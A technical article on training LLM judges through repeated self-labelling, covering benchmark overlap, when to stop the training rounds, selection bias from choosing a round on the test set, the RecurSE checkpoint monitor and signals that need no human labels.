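A judge can also score higher because its training resembles the test. About half of the Chat Hard pairs in RewardBench (226 of 456) come from two sets in which the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction. The worse answers in Wang and colleagues' training data are almost exactly like this, which may explain why their judge's later gains came mostly in Chat Hard and didn't extend to MT-Bench. The judge had probably become very good at spotting answers to the wrong instruction, which is useful but much narrower than judging better in general.

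A flat score may also mean that the judge has learned the test itself. Land and Bikel checked how often reward models agreed with labels that their method had identified as wrong. Most models agreed with about 38% of these labels, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which holds the record score of 84.1 on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78%. Its training data may have included some of the test pairs, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but its answers alone can't show which.

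A newer benchmark may not remove the overlap. The Focus category of RewardBench 2 also uses answers to slightly altered instructions, and the best models already score above 98% on it. For a judge trained on off-target answers, higher scores in the factuality and precise-instruction categories would be better evidence of general improvement.

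## How to decide which round should be the last

Developers of a self-trained judge have to decide when to stop running rounds and which round's judge to keep. Another round often takes little compute. Lin and colleagues, for example, used about 400 GPU-hours for all the data generation and training of their vision-language judge. Developers usually stop because the next judge may be worse, or because they can no longer tell whether it is better. Their stopping rules differ mainly in what they measure and how they treat a single bad round.

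### Four rounds of a vision-language judge

Lin and colleagues, at Meta, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for four rounds. Their 100,000 prompts came from LLaVA-OneVision, a public collection of image tasks, with at most 10,000 from any one part. The retention rate rose from 19% to 43% over the four rounds. The table shows the model's accuracy on two benchmarks. Each overall score is the unweighted average of the categories below it.

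| | Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VL-RewardBench** | 0.383 | 0.452 | 0.521 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
| General | 0.297 | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.425 | 0.503 |
| Hallucination | 0.304 | 0.362 | 0.529 | 0.426 | 0.514 |
| Reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 | 0.580 | 0.612 | 0.596 |
| **Multimodal RewardBench** | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| General | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.591 | 0.599 | 0.591 |
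| Knowledge | 0.506 | 0.532 | 0.506 | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Reasoning | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.531 |
| Safety | 0.317 | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.307 | 0.329 |
| Visual questions | 0.565 | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.689 |

The team's rule was to stop once the score on either benchmark improved by less than 1%, in relative terms, over three consecutive rounds. It stopped after the fourth round, before either benchmark met that rule. The relative gains were 18.0%, 15.3%, −6.3% and 10.2% on VL-RewardBench, and 4.0%, 0.4%, 3.3% and 0.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. Neither benchmark had even two consecutive rounds below 1%, and the smallest total gain over three consecutive rounds was 3.9%, so the rule wasn't met whether it refers to each round's gain or to the total. The team mentions diminishing returns after the fourth round but reports no later rounds, so its reason for stopping there is unclear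 from the published scores.

The difference between the two readings would matter in a longer run. Three rounds that each gain 0.9% would end the loop under the first reading, although together they would raise the score by 2.7%. The total gain is also easier to measure, because a 1% relative gain on Multimodal RewardBench is only about 0.005, less than the standard error of about 0.007 for a test with 5,211 pairs.

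Five of the eight categories scored highest before the fourth round, so the best round depends partly on what the judge is for. The dip on VL-RewardBench in the third round came mainly from the hallucination category, which tests whether a judge notices claims that the image doesn't support. The hallucination score fell by 0.103 and then recovered most of the loss, although the paper's text describes the gains in this category as monotonic. The flat General score on Multimodal RewardBench also combines two opposite changes. Accuracy at spotting correct answers rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on one of the datasets behind it and fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on the other.

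Performance on safety barely changed, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of deliberately toxic or biased answers in their training pairs. More rounds with the same kind of pairs would probably not have helped. When one category stays flat, that can be a reason to change the training pairs instead of stopping.

Lin and colleagues report two different final scores on VL-RewardBench. The abstract gives 0.51, both in the paper and on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, while the paper's table gives 0.538. The table's figure is probably right, because it matches the average of the three categories and no round in the table averaged 0.51.

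The team also compared the judge's reasoning by hand on 20 random examples, without knowing which round each piece came from. The later reasoning was better in 11 examples and the earlier in two. In one example, two descriptions of a photograph gave different colours for a bus. The first-round judge called both accurate and preferred the more detailed one, while the third-round judge marked down the description with the wrong colour. Twenty examples are too few to choose between neighbouring rounds, but a check like this can show whether a higher score comes with better reasoning.

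### Choosing a round on the test set

Lin and colleagues based their stopping rule on the same benchmarks they used to report their results. Chu and colleagues did the same with J-Zero, but their rule was stricter. They stopped a method as soon as the Solver's average fell on either the checkable or the open-ended benchmarks, and kept the round before the fall. The rule selected the second round for R-Zero and G-Zero, while J-Zero never triggered it.

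Choosing a round by its test score makes the result look better than it is, because a high score is partly luck. Suppose five successive judges are equally good and each score has a standard error of $s$. The highest of the five will on average exceed the judges' true accuracy by about

$$1.16\, s\sqrt{1-r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the errors in their scores. With $s$ = 0.7 points and independent errors, the inflation is about 0.8 points. Successive judges take the same test and make many of the same mistakes, so $r$ is usually well above zero and the inflation smaller. With $r$ = 0.5 it would be about 0.6 points. That is still as large as some of the gains that researchers report for a whole round.

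Stopping at the first fall in score can also end a loop that is still improving, because scores vary randomly. If a model truly gains 0.5 points per round and the measured change has a standard error of 0.8 points, the score will fall by chance in about 27% of rounds. If the developers track two such scores and stop when either one falls, the chance of stopping rises to about 46% per round, assuming the errors are independent.

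Stopping when a score falls, as J-Zero's rule does, can miss a later recovery because nobody runs the next round. The vision-language judge's VL-RewardBench score fell in the third round, so a developer using this rule would have kept the second-round judge, which scored 0.521 on both benchmarks. The fourth-round judge scored 0.538 and 0.539. The graph in the J-Zero paper shows each method only up to its best round. Chu and colleagues say that R-Zero and G-Zero both declined after the second round, but without the later scores, readers can't see how steep or steady the decline was.

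These problems affect J-Zero's own results less. Both of its averages rose in every round. If one of them had only been fluctuating around a fixed level, the chance of all 11 scores, including the starting one, being in rising order would be $1/11!$, or about one in 40 million. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench also wasn't used to choose the final round, so its improvement there isn't a result of selection.

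The rule is nevertheless a poor guide to when a judge should stop training, because it measures the Solver. J-Zero's Solver kept pace with the full system for three rounds even when the judge was frozen. The Solver's score could also fall because the tasks had become unsuitable, even though the judge was still improving.

Developers can avoid selecting a round on the test set by splitting their labelled pairs in two, using one half to choose the round and the other to report the result. The result will be less precise, because halving a test set raises the standard error by about 40%. They could also fix the number of rounds in advance, which avoids selection but may leave them with a judge that has already started to decline. If the judge gets worse after a round, they can run a few more before choosing, in case it recovers.

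### A monitor that also checks the checker

*RecurSE* builds a monitor for this choice. Because the judge and the copy that scores its evaluations update together in small steps, *RecurSE* chooses among saved checkpoints instead of separate rounds. For the main model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, it saves a checkpoint every ten steps over 200 steps.

The monitor uses 100 prompts, 20 from each of five fields such as medicine and creative writing. Most of the prompts come with two or three hard criteria, and there are about 250 in all. LLMs proposed the right verdict on each criterion and people checked it. These labels never enter the training reward. At each checkpoint, the monitor is

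$$V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3},$$

where $A$ is the share of the judge's verdicts that are right and $e$ is the average error in the copy's scores, as a fraction of the four-point scale:

$$e = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{|S - U|}{4}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the copy's score for an evaluation, and $U$ is the score the evaluation deserved, which is four times the share of its verdicts that were right. If the judge gets half of the criteria right, $U$ is 2. If the copy gives that evaluation a 3, its error is one quarter.

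The factor of 2 comes from the way the judge learns. Training depends on the differences between the scores of several evaluations of the same answer. Write $d = S - U$ for the error in one of the copy's scores. For two evaluations $i$ and $j$, the error in the difference is $d_i - d_j$, which can't be larger than the two separate errors added together:

$$|d_i - d_j| \le |d_i| + |d_j|.$$

The right-hand side divided by 4 is $2e$ on average. The team therefore counts the copy's error twice and the judge's error once, then divides the sum by 3 to keep $V$ between 0 and 1.

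At step 130, the judge was right on 73.7% of the criteria and the copy's scores were off by 1.03 points on average, so

$$V = \frac{0.737 + 2(1 - 1.03/4)}{3} \approx 0.74.$$

This was the highest value in the run. The same calculation gives about 0.60 at the start and 0.70 at step 200, when the judge's accuracy had risen to 75.9% but the copy's average error had grown to 1.32 points.

The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't prove that 2 is the right weight. If the copy became more generous by one point on every evaluation, neither the differences nor the training would change, but $V$ could fall by as much as 0.17. $U$ is also a questionable choice, because the copy is instructed to consider how well the judge explains its verdicts, while $U$ measures only whether the verdicts are right. If a judge reaches the right verdicts by bad reasoning and the copy lowers the score for that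 reason, $V$ gets worse.

The team reports that any weight from about 1.6 to 11 selects the checkpoint at step 130 for Qwen and at step 160 for a smaller model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B. But a weight of 2 is near the bottom of that range, and equal weights would apparently have selected a different Qwen checkpoint.

### What happened after step 130

The next table compares the 9-billion-parameter judge before training, at the checkpoint with the highest $V$, and at the end of training. The "All criteria" test uses the same 100 prompts but includes every criterion, not only the hard ones. ProfBench consists of professional tasks with about 29 criteria each.

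| Test | Untrained | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria (%) | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| All criteria (%) | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
| HealthBench (%) | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| RubricBench (%) | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| ProfBench (%) | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |
| CheckEval (correlation) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Accuracy on the hard criteria rose while every other score fell, so a developer who looked only at the hard criteria would have kept training. Across all criteria, the judge's error rate more than doubled, from 4.7% to 10.3%. The judge must therefore have become much worse at the easier criteria.

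This supports stopping near step 130, but it doesn't show that the developers needed to measure the copy's errors. Plain accuracy on all the criteria also peaked at step 130, so it would have led to the same choice. A panel of LLMs labelled that test, with Claude settling disagreements, and no human had to check the labels. The fault may have been in testing only hard criteria, not in relying on accuracy.

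*RecurSE* also compared its monitor with simpler ways of choosing a checkpoint. For each of the four outside tests, it measured how far the chosen checkpoint's score fell below the best checkpoint's score, then averaged the shortfalls.

| Way of choosing | Qwen step | Shortfall | Gemma step | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor $V$ | 130 | 1.20 | 160 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy on the hard criteria | 180 | 5.41 | 160 | 0.49 |
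| Correlation of the copy's scores with $U$ | 200 | 5.51 | 110 | 1.23 |
| Last checkpoint | 200 | 5.51 | 200 | 0.95 |

The average overstates the advantage of step 130 over step 200 on Qwen because it counts a change of 0.01 in the CheckEval correlation as one point, although the paper warns against comparing correlations with percentage points. More than half of the difference between the two steps comes from CheckEval. On the other three tests, step 130 is better by 2.5 points on average, which is still a useful gain.

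The monitor mattered much less for the other models. For Gemma, selecting by accuracy on the hard criteria gave the same checkpoint. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, the final judge scored slightly higher than the selected one on RubricBench (81.9% against 80.6%), matched it on CheckEval and was within 0.1 points of it on HealthBench. Only one of the three models therefore provides a clear case for stopping early.

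### How precisely 100 prompts can locate the best checkpoint

The team estimated the uncertainty in $V$ by repeatedly resampling the 100 prompts. At step 130, the 95% interval ran from 0.685 to 0.797. The starting value of about 0.60 is well below this interval, so the early improvement is clear. But the value of 0.70 at step 200 is inside it, so the interval alone doesn't show that step 130 was better than the end of training.

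Comparing the two checkpoints prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, because an unusually hard prompt lowers both values. The paper doesn't give an interval for the difference. More labels would also help, but slowly, since halving the width of the interval would take about 400 prompts.

As another check, the team divided the prompts into three groups and recalculated $V$ three times, leaving out one group each time. The best Qwen checkpoint was 130 twice and 140 once, and the best Gemma checkpoint was 160 twice and 170 once. This consistency is encouraging, but any two samples share half their prompts, so their results should be similar anyway.

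The highest of 20 values is also partly luck, like the highest of several test scores. The team acknowledges this and uses $V$ to identify a range of steps, about 120 to 140 for Qwen, rather than one exact step. It leaves a formal correction for repeated testing to future work. The method still avoids the problem with stopping at the first fall, because it runs the full training budget and then returns the checkpoint with the highest $V$.

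HealthBench provides better evidence because it was not used to choose the checkpoint. The judge's accuracy on HealthBench and the accuracy of the copy's scores there both peaked near step 130 and then declined. The small monitor therefore seems to have indicated the right region in this run, although its interval is too wide to separate nearby checkpoints.

### Signals that need no human labels

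The retention rate costs nothing to measure, because every filter produces it. A rising rate usually means that the judge agrees with more of the labels. With a filter that checks both answer orders, the rate is the product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{same choice in both orders}) \times P(\text{matches the label} \mid \text{same choice in both orders}).$$

A judge that guessed at random would keep 25% of pairs. The vision-language seed kept only 19%, which suggests a strong position bias or many unusable outputs. Suppose it made the same choice in both orders on 30% of pairs and matched the label on 63% of those, which gives 19%. If training raised the first figure to 68% and left the second unchanged, the judge would keep 43% of pairs. It would be more consistent, but no more accurate on the pairs where it was consistent. Reporting the two figures separately would show whether this had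 happened.

Harder pairs lower the retention rate even if the judge has improved, so developers should run successive judges on the same pool before comparing their rates. A rising rate doesn't show that the labels are right. The vision-language judge's rate more than doubled while its safety score barely changed.

A rate that stops rising may be more informative than one that keeps rising, because it suggests the judge is running out of new training material. One judge trained by He and colleagues barely improved once its training set stopped growing, and Huang, Fan and colleagues made it a rule to stop when there were too few suitable pairs.

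The share of readable outputs can also be tracked without extra work, but in *RecurSE* it fell too late. The share of the copy's outputs that contained a valid score rose from 87% to 96% by step 130. A rule that stopped training when this share fell more than 5% from its peak would have stopped at step 160, after performance on the outside tests had begun to decline. At least 99% of the judge's own verdicts were readable throughout, so tracking them would not have revealed the decline.

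Agreement between successive judges measures whether the labels are still changing. The clearest measurements come from stock-market research. *DDSL* (Gu, Zhu and Geng, 2026) labelled days in stock-price histories with one of nine market states, such as a falling market that is about to rise. A neural network learned the labels, which were then revised using its predictions and price-based rules. The experiment had no LLM judge and no human verdicts, so it is only an analogy.

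Over five rounds, the share of labels that changed fell from 20–22% in the first to 3–5% in the last. The first two rounds provided 76–81% of the improvement in how well the network could predict the labels, and the gain in the last round was about the size of the variation between repeated runs. By this measure, stopping when fewer than 5% of labels changed would have ended the loop at about the right time.

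But the network was predicting labels that it had helped to shape. A separate measure, how clearly the nine states differed in their price movements, peaked after the first round, which changed about a fifth of the labels, and then declined in every later round for all four sets of stocks. The labels still had some use for the three sets of Chinese stocks, where predicted recoveries were followed by larger price gains, relative to a control group, after five rounds than before the first. On the American NASDAQ 100, the effect had the opposite sign and grew stronger.

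For LLM judges, agreement between successive rounds can likewise show that a loop has settled, but not whether its labels are good. In the earlier example of a judge that favours long answers, suppose each judge gives one independent verdict per pair. Successive judges then agree on 63%, 72% and 80% of pairs over the three rounds, while accuracy goes from 62.4% to 62.7% and then 59.7%. A developer who took growing agreement as a sign of progress would keep the least accurate of the three judges.

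Gu and colleagues tried another check that LLM developers could use. They trained a second network of a different type on the same labels but never let it influence those labels. On stocks from one Chinese index, the two networks predicted the labels almost equally well without feedback, differing by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap grew to 0.093 with strong feedback and to 0.171 when the first network's predictions replaced the labels entirely. The developer of an LLM judge could similarly train a model from another family on the same self-labels each round. If the judge learned them much better than the other model did, the labels would probably be drifting towards the judge's own tendencies. This check would miss faults that any model can learn easily, such as a preference for longer answers, because both models would learn them equally well.
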